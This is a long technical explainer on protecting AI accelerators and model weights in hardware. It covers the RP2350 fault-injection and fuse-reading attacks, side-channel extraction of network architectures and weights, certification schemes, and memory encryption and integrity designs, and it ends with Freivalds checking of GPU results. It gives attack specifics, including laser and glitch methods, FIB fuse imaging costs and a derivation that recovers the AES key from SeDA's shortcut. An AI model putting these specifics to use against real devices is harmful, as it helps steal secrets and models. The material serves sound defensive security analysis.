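Aedan Cullen's attack exploited a check designed to detect power faults. While starting up, the chip reads its security settings from OTP memory, and close to each critical read it also reads a known value, 0x333333, which should come out wrong if the memory loses power. But Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* explains that the memory can keep returning the last value it read while its power is down. If the power drops just after one of these test reads, the chip receives 0x333333 in place of its real settings, and the next test read still returns the expected value. Interpreted as settings, those bits disable both the Arm and RISC-V cores but leave debugging enabled. The setting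 that disables the Arm cores takes precedence, so the chip starts its RISC-V cores with the debug port open.

This attack is also hard to classify because it acts through a power pin but uses a chip specially prepared with irreversible modifications, according to the equipment list in Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix*.

Marius Muench found a gap between two pieces of boot code. The code that receives a restart command over USB checks the command carefully and resists faults, but the function that carries out the restart relies on those checks. Skipping one instruction there makes the chip restart at an address the attacker chooses, which holds unsigned code. The glitch detectors missed this because, as Muench and colleagues explain, the developers had calibrated them for the chip's normal 150 MHz clock, and the USB code runs on a slower one. Muench spent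 several months on the attack, many of them on dead ends.

Hextree used electromagnetic pulses instead. The detectors sit at fixed places on the chip, and a pulse from a small coil can disturb one area without reaching them. Hextree caused two faults in the code that locks the memory pages, which left a page readable through the ordinary USB tool. Hextree also tested the detectors with voltage glitches. At their highest sensitivity, the detectors caught many glitches but missed enough to make an attack feasible with some effort.

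Kévin Courdesses carried out the laser attack with equipment he built himself. *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (courk, 2025), on his blog, describes how a single fault defeats secure boot. The laser pulse arrives after the chip has copied the firmware into memory and just before it computes the hash for the signature check. The chip then hashes different data, a genuine signed program that the attacker chose. The signature check passes, so the chip runs the unsigned program.

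None of the five attacks exploited a weakness in the cryptography. In the laser attack, the signature scheme worked as intended, but the chip checked the wrong data. Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated how well its glitch detectors worked, how hard it was to inject several faults, and how much laser equipment cost. *Security Highlight* (2025), published by Keysight, which sells test equipment, puts the price of low-cost laser systems below €1,000.

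Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced a corrected version of the chip, A4, in July 2025. Its new boot code and new circuitry around the OTP memory block all the attacks except the fuse reading. The boot code is part of the chip's wiring, so a device with the original chip can't download the fix. The device's owner can block Muench's and Hextree's attacks by changing settings, though this disables some features, but there was no such workaround for the false guard value or the laser.

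The corrected chip was broken after about fourteen months. In September 2026 Ledger Donjon, the security team of the cryptocurrency hardware wallet maker Ledger, recovered a secret from an A4 that it had set up to match the original challenge, with the glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity. The team's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) reports that the attack targeted a register (a small store inside the chip) that trusted software can use to turn debugging back on, even after someone has permanently disabled it. Working transistors emit a faint glow. The team compared images of this glow to find roughly where the register was, then fired laser pulses at two nearby positions to set the two bits the attack needed. A debugger could then read the secret after a reset that halted the chip before its firmware could lock the memory.

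The permanent setting was still stored correctly, but the register overrode it. Ledger Donjon put the laboratory equipment at about $250,000, far more than Courdesses had available. August (2026), in *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350*, still describes the chip as fairly secure, all things considered. That seems right for a one-dollar part, since most chips in its price range have never been tested in a public challenge like this.

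### Photographing a key

The attack that the revision left unfixed doesn't need a working chip. The RP2350 stores its OTP bits in antifuses. Each is a transistor with a very thin insulating layer, and programming a 1 punches a permanent conducting path through it. The damage is too small to see with an ordinary electron microscope, and Synopsys, which designed the memory, advertised its contents as "virtually impossible to detect using physical attack".

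Before 2025, the known ways to read such a bit were slow. One was to cut out a slice and image it with a more powerful transmission electron microscope, at roughly $3,000 per bit. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025), Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues at the security company IOActive estimated that reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars. They looked for the electrical effect of the damage instead of the damage itself.

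They ground the chip down until the metal contacts of the memory cells were exposed, then scanned it with a focused ion beam. The beam leaves positive charge on everything it hits. This charge drains through the damaged insulator of a programmed cell but stays on a blank one. Charge on the surface reduces how many electrons escape to the detector, so blank cells look dark and programmed cells look bright. Failure analysts had used this technique, passive voltage contrast, for years to find manufacturing defects.

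The team needed two test chips and about three days of laboratory time to work out which spot corresponded to which address. They then imaged one of the memory's 24 bit planes (4,096 cells) in about an hour. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the process on blank chips, then one to two days for each target. A full copy of the memory might take another day. A focused ion beam (FIB) system costs several hundred thousand dollars, plus tens of thousands a year to run, but the University of Washington rented one to commercial users for $200 an hour, with staff assistance at $165 an hour.

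The images don't show every bit separately. Two cells share each contact, and the contact looks bright if either cell holds a 1. In other words, the attacker sees the logical OR of two bits:

seen = a OR b

A dark contact means that both bits are 0. A bright one could mean 01, 10 or 11. How much this matters depends on what the developer stored in the paired cells:

- If they are blank, the attacker sees the key exactly. Zonenberg and colleagues think this is common, because the chip sets permissions for a whole page of memory at once and many developers will put a single key in each page.
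- If they hold another random key, about 32 of a 128-bit key's contacts will be dark and give away a 0. At each of the other 96, the key bit is 1 with probability two thirds, which leaves about 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The total is about 88 bits, still too many to guess, although error-correcting data stored beside the keys would reduce it.
- If they hold the exact opposite of the key, every contact is bright and the image gives away nothing.

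IOActive recommended the last arrangement as a defence for the RP2350. Its researchers expect a better version of the attack to get around this defence by grounding half of the memory's control wires so that only one cell in each pair responds. Their first attempt failed, and in August 2025 Zonenberg and colleagues said they hadn't had time to try again. Raspberry Pi said IOActive had "(almost)" demonstrated extraction, which is fair for the general case but slightly understates the attack when the paired cells are blank.

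Reading the RP2350's fuses exposes the key that decrypts its firmware, but it doesn't let anyone sign new firmware, because for secure boot the fuses hold only the hash of a public key, which isn't a secret. A root of trust that supports attestation is more exposed, because its fuses hold the device secret that every signed report depends on.

Zonenberg and colleagues therefore advise chip designers to encrypt stored secrets with a circuit outside the memory. A memory's regular pattern makes it easy to spot under a microscope, while an encryption circuit can be hard to find among millions of similar-looking gates. The Caliptra root of trust applies the same idea by storing its device seed in obfuscated form. This makes the attack harder, but the attacker needs to reverse engineer the circuit only once per design.

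### From a 40-nanometre chip to a modern accelerator

The RP2350 is made on a 40-nanometre process, several generations behind data-centre chips. Zonenberg and colleagues believe that the physics behind their attack applies to antifuses from many factories and generations, but as of early 2025 they had tested only one memory design at one size. Their results don't show how clearly the bright and dark spots would differ on a much smaller cell.

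An accelerator's size protects it from this kind of attack less than one might expect. An RP2350 measures about 5.5 square millimetres and Nvidia's H100 about 814, so the H100 has roughly 150 times more silicon to search. But the RP2350's whole fuse memory takes up only 0.08 square millimetres, and the attacker can ignore or even ruin the rest of the chip. The attacker also never switches the accelerator on, so it doesn't matter that it draws hundreds of watts and needs several chips in its package to work.

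Fault injection requires the chip to run while the attacker disturbs it. Large accelerators normally sit face down in their packages, so removing the cooler and lid exposes the back of the silicon, which is the side a laser attack needs. But the running chip still needs cooling, and the cooler would normally cover that side. An attacker who targets the first moments of start-up may get by with less cooling, because the arithmetic units are probably still idle.

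Smaller transistors are also harder to target individually with a laser, because infrared light can't focus to a spot much smaller than about a micrometre, which covers many transistors on a modern chip. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026) reports a related limit in imaging. At 22 nanometres, infrared images couldn't resolve a single memory cell, although they could still put bounds on how many cells a block of memory might contain. A laser spot that hits a group of transistors can still cause a fault, but setting exactly two bits, as Ledger did, is likely to be harder.

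The mistakes in the RP2350's boot code are probably more relevant to accelerators than the optics are. Muench's attack worked because one function trusted a check that another had made, and Courdesses's worked because the chip could hash one program and run another. The root of trust inside an accelerator is also a small processor that runs boot code from read-only memory, and its programmers can make similar mistakes. The RP2350 results don't show whether any particular accelerator has them.

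An accelerator's high price helps protect it from probing. IOActive expects a real attacker to buy several samples in case one breaks, which is a trivial expense at a dollar each but a serious one at tens of thousands. The price also limits public research, so the shortage of published break-ins on data-centre GPUs is weak evidence that they are hard to break into.

### Listening to the arithmetic

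Power and electromagnetic measurements leave the chip closed and working normally. Engineers usually start by testing whether a chip leaks at all. In a common version of the test, they record its power use many times while it processes one fixed input, and many times while it processes random ones. Then they compare the two averages at each moment with Welch's t-statistic:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

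Here m₁ and m₂ are the average measurements in the two sets, s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of recordings, called traces. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. With equal noise in both sets, the test can detect a difference of about 6% of one standard deviation from 10,000 traces per set, and about 0.6% from a million. Adding noise therefore means an attacker needs more traces, but it doesn't remove the leak.

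Waszkiewicz (2026), in *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA*, ran this test on the AES cipher in an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. With 20,000 traces per configuration, the power measurements crossed the threshold at 84 points and the electromagnetic ones at 10, which fails under ISO/IEC 17825, the international standard for the test. The test shows only that the signal depends on the data, so failing it doesn't mean the key was recovered. The failure still matters for accelerators because most protected designs use an AES engine to encrypt their external memory.

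Careful design can help a lot against power attacks. Raspberry Pi's second challenge offered $20,000 for a practical power attack on the RP2350's hardened AES code, which splits each sensitive value into random parts and shuffles the order of operations. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reported in early 2026 that nobody had won after almost six months. The company then removed the shuffling to make the task easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. Its own engineers could tell a key of all zeros from a key of all ones but couldn't narrow down a realistic key. The prize may have been too small to attract people with the necessary skills, as one reader commented.

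Attacks on neural networks use the same statistics to recover the architecture or the weights. The overall shape of a trace reveals the architecture, because larger layers take longer and different operations produce different patterns. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) used radiation from Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator for small devices, to recover each layer's type, size, filter settings and activation function with 99.91% accuracy, but it did not recover the weights. The attack built its reference patterns layer by layer as it ran, so it also worked on previously unseen networks.

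Recovering a weight means isolating much smaller variations. Suppose the attacker knows the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on that a chip multiplies by a secret eight-bit weight. The weight has only 256 possible values. For each candidate w, the attacker predicts how many ones the binary form of each product contains, because that number affects the power the chip uses. Then the attacker compares the predictions with the measured signal:

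score(w) = correlation between ones(w · xᵢ) and signalᵢ

With enough measurements, the right candidate should score highest, although closely related values can be hard to tell apart. The attacker can choose the inputs to the first layer. Each later layer takes its inputs from the one before, so the attacker must work through the network in order, and mistakes in an early layer can spoil the predictions for a later one.

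In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) used electromagnetic measurements to recover the architecture and weights of small networks on microcontrollers. These chips do one multiplication at a time, which makes the signal fairly easy to interpret. GPUs do many at once, but this doesn't always hide the signal. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) extracted parameters of real image-recognition networks from Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers with a GPU for use in robots and cameras.

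This weakens the argument from Hua and colleagues that physical side channels threaten weights far less than keys. It doesn't refute that argument, because nobody in these experiments attacked a key and a set of weights on the same chip and compared the effort. The demonstrations also used small devices and image networks, while a data-centre GPU runs many more operations in parallel and a large language model has thousands of times more weights. But for a camera or a medical scanner, it is no longer safe to leave power and radiation out of the threat model on the grounds that weights are too hard to measure.

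### How certificates grade resistance

A buyer can't repeat these experiments on every chip, so certification schemes try to grade resistance to attack. The US government's FIPS 140 standard has four levels for modules that perform cryptography. Skorobogatov's thesis summarises the physical requirements of an earlier edition, FIPS 140-2. Level 1 sets basic requirements, and level 2 adds seals or coatings that show signs of tampering, or locks that resist picking. Level 3 is meant to keep an intruder away from the secrets inside. Level 4 requires a protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction.

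The current edition, FIPS 140-3, keeps the four levels and requires protection against fault injection at level 4. It also has a separate category for non-invasive attacks such as power analysis, the kind that ISO/IEC 17825 tests for. A product's overall level may not show how well the chip itself is protected, because the certified module's boundary may be a circuit board or a whole box. In that case the seals and sensors may all be outside the chip package, and an attacker who gets through them reaches an ordinary chip.

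Common Criteria evaluators try to break the product and give each attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access to samples and equipment it requires. The total is the attack potential. A product certified against high attack potential should withstand every attack the evaluators can think of that scores below that level. For smart cards, they score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. This is useful for attacks like IOActive's fuse reading, which takes one to two weeks to develop and a day or two to repeat on another chip.

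Neither scheme can account for attack tools that later become cheaper. Skorobogatov warned in 2005 that a chip's security level doesn't last, because someone may find a low-cost attack or the equipment for one may become available second-hand. Lasers posed the same problem for the RP2350's glitch detectors. Thomas Roth of Hextree, which helped run the challenge, said that fault injection had moved from professional laboratories to "essentially anyone with some basic skill". Some products also lack certification, and the main server platforms that ANSSI looked at had no Common Criteria certificates.

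### One key for every device, or one key each

The cost of opening a chip matters less than what the attacker gains by opening it. Suppose the scanner company has sold 10,000 scanners with a paid diagnostic feature, which each scanner unlocks with a key stored in its fuses. A pirate who can sell illegal unlocks for $50 each decides to read the fuses, as IOActive did.

The preparation takes 80 hours of skilled work, at an invented wage of $150 an hour, and 24 hours on a rented FIB with staff assistance, at $365 an hour. That comes to $20,760. Each target chip then needs another 16 hours of work and 4 hours on the machine, or $3,860. Write F for the preparation, c for the cost of each chip, v for the price of an unlock and n for the number of scanners. The pirate's profit is:

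- with one shared key: n·v − F − c
- with a different key in each scanner: n·(v − c) − F

If all the scanners share a key, the pirate opens one chip, spends $24,620, or about $2.50 per scanner, and sells 10,000 unlocks for a total of $500,000. If every scanner has its own key, the pirate has to spend $3,860 on each chip to earn $50. Reading the fuses also destroys the chip, so an individual key is useless once extracted, while a shared key still works in the other 9,999 scanners.

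The same reasoning is behind the advice from Zonenberg and colleagues to give each device its own key, or to use public-key methods that leave no valuable long-term secret on the chip. Per-device keys limit what each success is worth, though neither measure makes probing harder. These keys will fail if v is greater than c, for example if the secret on one device is a hospital's patient records.

The argument is weaker for model weights, because all 10,000 scanners decrypt the same weights even if each has its own key. A competitor who wants the model has to open only one chip, and $24,620 is cheap compared with the cost of training a good diagnostic model. Deriving the keys from tiny manufacturing variations in each chip would leave no key in the fuses for an attacker to read, but every chip would still decrypt the same weights.

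Individual keys help the company limit the damage after a theft. If it notices a thief impersonating one scanner, it can remove that scanner from the key server's list before next year's model comes out. With a shared key, it would have to cut off every hospital that bought a scanner to stop the thief.

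## How can a trusted chip use memory and processors it does not trust?

A model with 7 billion one-byte weights takes up 7 gigabytes, but the chip that Hua and colleagues simulated for GuardNN has only 24 megabytes of internal memory. Nearly all of the model therefore has to sit in external memory, where, under the trusted-chip assumption, an attacker can read and change everything. The chip can still use that memory if it encrypts what it sends out and checks what comes back. Similarly, a small trusted processor can hand work to a fast untrusted GPU and check the answers. Both methods take extra time, which most research on protected accelerators tries to reduce.

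### Substituting, moving and replaying data

The three attacks on memory that Lie and colleagues described for XOM work against neural networks too. Suppose the customer with the medical scanner puts an interposer between the chip and its memory module. Even without the key, the customer can overwrite a block with made-up ciphertext (substitution), swap the encrypted weights of two layers (relocation), or put back yesterday's scan so that the scanner diagnoses the wrong patient (replay). Encryption alone detects none of this, and how much an authentication tag detects depends on what it covers:

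| Protection | Substitution | Relocation | Replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption alone | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Tag over the ciphertext | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| Tag over ciphertext and address | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| Tag over ciphertext, address and a counter in the same memory | Detects | Detects | Misses, because the attacker can restore the old counter too |
| The same tag, with the counter on the chip or under a hash tree | Detects | Detects | Detects |

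### Encryption with and without a counter

Most of the accelerator designs use AES in counter mode. An earlier example combined the data U with a secret pad. Hua and colleagues, in the MgX paper, give the formula for making the pad:

V = U ⊕ AES(K; PA ‖ VN)

V is the ciphertext, K is the memory key, and PA is the block's physical address. VN is a version number that increases each time the chip writes the block, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The chip can compute the pad while it waits for the data, because it already has the address and the version number. Only the exclusive-or remains when the data arrives, so decryption adds very little delay.

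The pad must never repeat. If the chip encrypts two values with the same pad, anyone can combine the ciphertexts and cancel it:

V₁ ⊕ V₂ = U₁ ⊕ U₂

If one of the values is all zeros, the attacker can read the other. The version number doesn't have to be secret, but an attacker must not be able to reset it to an earlier value. If the chip reads an old version number from memory and adds one, it may encrypt new data with a pad it has already used.

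The tag uses a second key, K′:

T = MAC(K′; V ‖ PA ‖ VN)

The chip stores the tag, T, in memory near the data. Each time it reads the data, it recomputes the tag and stops if the result differs from T. With 8-byte tags, a random guess has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching.

AES-XTS, a mode that engineers first standardised for disks, has no counter. In slightly simplified form:

t = AES(K₂; PA)

V = AES(K₁; U ⊕ t) ⊕ t

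(In the full version, the chip encrypts the address of a larger unit and derives a different t for each 16-byte piece of it.) Because t depends on the address, the same data encrypts differently at different addresses. But t stays the same between writes to one address, so the same data there always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can see when a value returns, and old ciphertext still decrypts correctly. XTS does have one advantage over counter mode without tags. Flipping a ciphertext bit scrambles a whole 16-byte piece of data instead of flipping one chosen bit, so the attacker can't make a precise change like the one that turned a weight of 5 into −123.

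The main attraction of XTS is that the chip has no counters to store or fetch. *TNPU*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, describes Intel's move to XTS. The original version of SGX protected 128 MB of memory with counters, tags and a tree. The later server version encrypts all of the memory with XTS, but its hardware no longer detects changed or replayed data.

### A tree with its root on the chip

A chip that stores counters in external memory has to make sure that they are fresh. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, does this. For four blocks with version numbers c₁ to c₄, the chip computes:

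h₁₂ = H(c₁ ‖ c₂)

h₃₄ = H(c₃ ‖ c₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

Everything except the root can stay in untrusted memory. To read block 3, the chip fetches c₃, c₄ and h₁₂, recomputes h₃₄ and the root, and compares the result with the root it holds. If the customer has put back an old c₃, the recomputed h₃₄ changes and the root no longer matches. Putting back the old h₃₄ as well doesn't help, because the chip checks against the copy of the root stored inside it. When the chip writes a block, it raises the counter and updates the hashes on the path to the root.

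The tree has to cover only the counters, because the tag already ties each piece of ciphertext to its version number. Once the chip has the current number, old ciphertext fails the tag check. A few bytes on the chip are therefore enough to detect stale data in gigabytes of memory outside it.

These checks add memory traffic. In the conventional design that Hua and colleagues simulated for comparison with MgX, each node covers eight nodes below it, and protecting 8 GB takes six levels. The chip caches nodes it has recently checked, and adding levels made little difference to speed, presumably because the upper nodes were nearly always in the cache. Enlarging the cache didn't help much. A neural network streams through its weights and doesn't return to them until the next inference, by which time the cache has discarded their counters.

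### The bill for 7 billion weights

With 64-byte blocks, 7 billion one-byte weights fill about 109 million blocks. At 8 bytes each, the tags take up 875 MB. The counters take up about the same, because the conventional design packs eight 56-bit version numbers and their own tag into a 64-byte line. The upper levels of the tree add a seventh of the counters' size, or 125 MB. The total is almost 1.9 GB of security data for 7 GB of weights, or 27%.

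With 512-byte blocks, there are only 13.7 million blocks, and the tags shrink to about 109 MB. The chip has to fetch a whole block to check any part of it, but this hardly matters for weights it reads in order.

A language model that serves one user reads nearly all its weights for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so memory bandwidth usually limits its speed. When it does, tags of 875 MB slow the model down by about an eighth and tags of 109 MB by about 1.6%. A chip that serves many users at once reads the weights once for all of them and may have bandwidth to spare, so the tags slow it down less.

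### One version number for all the weights

A general-purpose processor needs a counter for every block because a program may write to any address at any time. Weights don't change during inference, so the chip writes each block only once, when it loads the model. All 109 million counters would then hold the same number, which the chip can keep in a single register.

Blocks can safely share a version number because the address also goes into the pad, so no two blocks get the same pad. Replaying old data fails too, because any older data at those addresses came from a previous model, which had a different version number, or from a previous session, which had different keys. Since the version number is stored on the chip, no hash tree is needed to protect it.

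The intermediate results of each layer, called features, do change with every input, but they change on a schedule. MgX therefore uses two on-chip counters, one for the models loaded so far (CTR_W) and one for the inputs received (CTR_I), and builds every version number from them:

VN for weights = CTR_W

VN for features = CTR_I ‖ layer number

For example, the scanner writes the features of layer 12 for its 500th scan with version number (500, 12), and for the next scan with (501, 12). If the customer puts back the older features, the chip checks them against a tag for (501, 12) and the check fails. The scheme requires that the chip never use a number twice for the same address and that each read use the number from the latest write. Skipped writes break neither rule, so the scheme also works with dynamic pruning.

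Training needs only a small change. The chip increases CTR_W each time it updates the weights, and gradients can share version numbers with features because they are stored at different addresses. Hua and colleagues found that the method also works for other chips with regular memory access patterns, such as video decoders, where the frame number can form part of the version number.

In the MgX paper's simulation of an open-source Xilinx accelerator running four image classifiers, conventional protection made inference 15% slower and training 24% slower, while MgX added less than 1% to either. The training figures are rough estimates, because the accelerator couldn't train networks and the simulation left out the weight updates. The slowdown also depends on block size. The MgX paper used one tag per kilobyte. When Xuan and colleagues simulated MgX on a different accelerator for the SeDA paper,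 it was 10.9% slower than no protection with 64-byte blocks and 4.3% slower with 512-byte blocks. Removing the counters and the tree therefore solves only about half of the problem, and the tags account for the rest.

### Who keeps track of the versions?

In MgX, the accelerator works out every version number itself. GuardNN lets the untrusted host supply the version numbers for reading features. A wrong number only gives the chip the wrong pad, so the data decrypts to noise. The chip uses its own counters for writing, where a repeated number would expose data. When integrity protection is on, the host's numbers also go into the signed hash of the instructions, so the user can check whether the host supplied the right ones.

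GuardNN is the only one of these designs whose inventors report building a prototype. The prototype runs on an FPGA and encrypts memory but doesn't check its integrity. On four image classifiers and eight hardware configurations, it was at most 3.1% slower than the unprotected accelerator. Most of that slowdown came from the encryption engines, and adding a fourth to the original three would cut the worst case to 1.9%.

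Hua and colleagues tested GuardNN's integrity protection only in simulation, on nine networks including the language model BERT. They report an average inference overhead of 1.05%, but they may have meant 1.05 times the original running time, which would be a 5% overhead. Their comparison table uses "1.05" in that sense for one of the networks, and the text beside it calls this a 5% overhead. Either figure is far below the 25% they found for conventional protection.

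TNPU, which Lee and colleagues developed at about the same time, tracks version numbers in software. It is meant for phone and car chips in which the main processor and the neural network accelerator share external memory. A program inside a TEE on the main processor keeps a table with one version number for each tensor (a block of numbers that the network handles as a unit). The program sends the tensor's version number to the accelerator with each instruction to load or store it.

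When a tensor is too large for the accelerator's internal memory, the program splits it into tiles and gives each tile its own number. In a matrix multiplication, the chip updates every tile equally often, so the numbers end up equal and the program merges them back into one. The table of these numbers needed 1.3 KB on average and 7.5 KB at most, and it is stored in a 128 MB region that a conventional tree protects.

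TNPU encrypts the tensors with AES-XTS and puts the version number only in the tag, so it detects replay, but an observer can still see when the same data returns to the same address. In simulations with 14 networks, TNPU cut the slowdown from 21.1% to 9.0% on a small accelerator and from 17.3% to 8.6% on a larger one. Nearly all the remaining slowdown comes from the tags, which add 8 bytes to every 64 bytes of data. TNPU also needs more trusted code than GuardNN, because a bug in the program that keeps the table could make TNPU accept old data.

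### When the memory is faster than the cipher

Encryption can slow an accelerator even without counters or tags. Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, pointed out that graphics memory delivered at least 160 GB per second, while a typical AES engine handled about 8. In their simulated GPU, six engines together could encrypt 48 GB per second, and matrix multiplication ran at about half speed.

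SEAL reduces encryption by ranking the rows of weights in each layer by the sum of their absolute values and leaving the rows with the smallest sums unencrypted. A layer computes Y = X·W, so an attacker who can read the input X and the output Y may be able to solve for the weights W. SEAL therefore also encrypts the part of X that is multiplied by the encrypted rows. It fully encrypts only a few layers at the beginning and end of the network, where the attacker may know the inputs or outputs.

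SEAL keeps each counter beside its data, in an extra memory chip like the one in error-correcting memory modules, so one access fetches both. In simulations with three image classifiers, the GPU completed 5–7% fewer instructions per cycle than without encryption.

The case for SEAL's security is weaker than for the other designs. Zuo and colleagues tested it with an attack that kept the weights SEAL leaves readable and retrained the missing ones, using 5,000 real images and 40,000 generated ones that they labelled by querying the protected model. This was only one attack, and a better one could do more with the readable weights. SEAL is also designed for an attacker who only reads traffic on the bus. An attacker who could write to memory might restore old counters and make the chip reuse its pads.

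Zuo and colleagues thought that adding more encryption engines would take up too much chip area. Hua and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for GuardNN, calculating that 344 small engines could keep up with the memory of Google's first TPU, at 34 GB per second, and would add only 0.3% to the chip's area and 1.8% to its power use. But an Nvidia H100's memory is about a hundred times as fast, and enough of the same engines to keep up with it would take up roughly 105 square millimetres and use 130 watts. That estimate assumes an old 28-nanometre process and a slow clock, so a current chip would need much less, but the overhead on a fast accelerator is not necessarily small.

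### A shortcut that exposes the key

SeDA tries to get more out of a single AES engine. One run of AES produces only 16 bytes of pad, so a 64-byte block normally needs four runs. Using the same pad for all four pieces would be quick but unsafe, as Xuan and colleagues explain. Neural networks produce many zeros, and the ciphertext of a piece that is all zeros is the pad itself. SeDA instead makes a different pad for each piece by combining one shared pad P with the round keys k₁, k₂ and so on, which AES derives from its main key in any case:

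padᵢ = P ⊕ kᵢ

Xuan and colleagues argue that this is as secure as running AES several times. It isn't, at least for AES with a 128-bit key. Suppose two neighbouring pieces contain the same data, such as the black corner of a scan. An attacker on the memory bus combines their ciphertexts, and both the data and P cancel:

V₁ ⊕ V₂ = k₁ ⊕ k₂

This difference is enough to find the main key. AES builds each round key from the previous one in four-byte words. If the words of k₁ are a₀ to a₃ and those of k₂ are b₀ to b₃, the rule is:

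b₀ = a₀ ⊕ f(a₃)

b₁ = a₁ ⊕ b₀

b₂ = a₂ ⊕ b₁

b₃ = a₃ ⊕ b₂

Here f is a public function that anyone can reverse. The attacker knows a₁ ⊕ b₁, which equals b₀ by the second line. In the same way, a₂ ⊕ b₂ gives b₁ and a₃ ⊕ b₃ gives b₂. By the first line, a₀ ⊕ b₀ equals f(a₃), so the attacker can reverse f to get a₃ and then b₃. The attacker then has all of k₂ and can run the rule backwards to get the main key, which decrypts the whole memory. A customer who owns the scanner could create the conditions for this attack by running it with nothing to scan.

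The 2026 co-design paper, also by Xuan and colleagues, uses nearly the same method but combines the shared pad with mixtures of round keys, chosen from 1,024 possibilities, which should make the main key harder to find. Its security argument, that a random-looking pad still looks random after the chip combines it with a fixed secret, holds for one pad, but two pads made from the same P differ by a fixed amount. If the chip uses the same mixtures for every block, an attacker who learns that difference once can remove it everywhere, and the attack on a shared pad works again.

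Neither paper tests the encryption against such attacks, and their experiments measure only speed, traffic, area and energy. The safe alternative is to run AES separately on each 16-byte piece, as GuardNN does, but this requires more AES engines.

### One tag for a whole layer

SeDA's other idea concerns the tags and doesn't depend on the shortcut. The chip combines the tags of all the blocks in a layer into one:

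T_layer = T₁ ⊕ T₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Tₙ

Combining the block tags gives the same result in any order, so if the tags covered only the blocks' contents, an attacker could shuffle the blocks undetected. SeDA therefore also includes each block's address, version number, layer and position in its tag. With one 8-byte tag per layer, a 7-billion-weight model with 32 layers would need 256 bytes of tags instead of 875 MB, and the chip could easily hold them all.

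The chip has to read the whole layer before it can compare the tags, and by then it has already used the data. In the third paper from the Hong Kong researchers, which presents Seculor, Xuan and colleagues consider this acceptable because anything that leaves the chip before the check is encrypted, and the chip discards the results if the tags don't match. This reasoning holds as long as outsiders can't see any effect of the altered data before the check. On a chip with dynamic pruning, the number of memory accesses might reveal such an effect.

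Large blocks create another problem for image networks. A convolution layer slides a small window across the image, and the chip works through the image in tiles that overlap. Two successive layers may also divide the same features differently. When the blocks don't line up with the tiles, the chip fetches and checks some data more than once. The co-design paper sets the block size with a greatest common divisor. If one layer uses tiles 8 values wide, the next uses tiles 6 wide, and they overlap by 2, the sizes to fit are:

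gcd(8 − 2, 6 − 2, 2) = gcd(6, 4, 2) = 2

Blocks 2 values wide then fit every boundary exactly.

Seculor sets these boundaries when it compiles the network, since the order of all the reads and writes is known by then. In one example, loading a tile required reading 48 encrypted values and 2 tags when the blocks matched the previous layer's tiles, 24 values and 3 tags when the blocks were thin slices, and 20 values and 2 tags with Seculor's blocks. Seculor doesn't change the encryption engine, so it doesn't use SeDA's shortcut.

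The costs in this table are relative to the same accelerator without protection, except for Seculor's, which are relative to earlier secure designs:

| Design | Workloads | Simulated or built | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEAL (2020) | 3 image classifiers | Simulated | 5–7% fewer instructions per cycle, without tamper detection |
| MgX (2020) | 4 image classifiers | Simulated | Under 1% |
| GuardNN, encryption only | 4 image classifiers | Built on an FPGA | Up to 3.1% |
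| GuardNN with integrity | 9 networks | Simulated | About 1% or 5%, depending on the reading |
| TNPU (2022) | 14 networks | Simulated | 8.6–9.0% |
| SeDA (2025) | 13 networks | Simulated | Under 1% time, up to 0.12% more memory traffic |
| Co-design (2026) | The same 13 networks | Simulated | SeDA's speed and traffic, under 1.6% more memory energy |
| Seculor (2026) | Convolutional networks | A scheduler for existing accelerators | 50.2% better performance and 91.2% less security traffic than earlier secure designs |

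Most of these networks are tiny by current standards. The largest in the TNPU tests needed 75.6 MB of memory, about a ninetieth of what 7 billion weights take up. The basic argument should also apply to large language models, because their weights don't change during inference either, but their memory use is less regular. Xuan and colleagues say that inputs of varying length, which are normal for language models, would require Seculor to adjust its plan while the model runs, which they leave for future work.

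### Checking a GPU's multiplication

All of these designs require a new or modified accelerator. A company that already owns ordinary GPUs could run its network inside a TEE on the main processor, but this is slow. In a comparison by Hua and colleagues, a simulated TEE on one processor core performed 0.81 billion operations per second when running the image classifier VGG-16, while GuardNN's small FPGA prototype performed 139 billion.

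*Slalom*, a 2019 paper by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, instead divides the work between the TEE and an untrusted GPU. The GPU does the matrix multiplications, because they make up almost all the arithmetic in a neural network. The TEE does the rest, including the simple non-linear functions between layers. The GPU might return wrong answers, so the TEE needs a way to check a multiplication that takes less work than redoing it.

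Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a check in 1977. Suppose the GPU receives the matrices W and X and returns Z, which should be their product. The TEE picks a random vector s and tests whether:

Z·s = W·(X·s)

Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. The check takes 3n², because it always multiplies a matrix by a vector. For n = 4,096, that is about 1,400 times fewer multiplications.

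Here is an example with two rows and two columns:

W = [1 2; 3 4]

X = [5 6; 7 8]

W·X = [19 22; 43 50]

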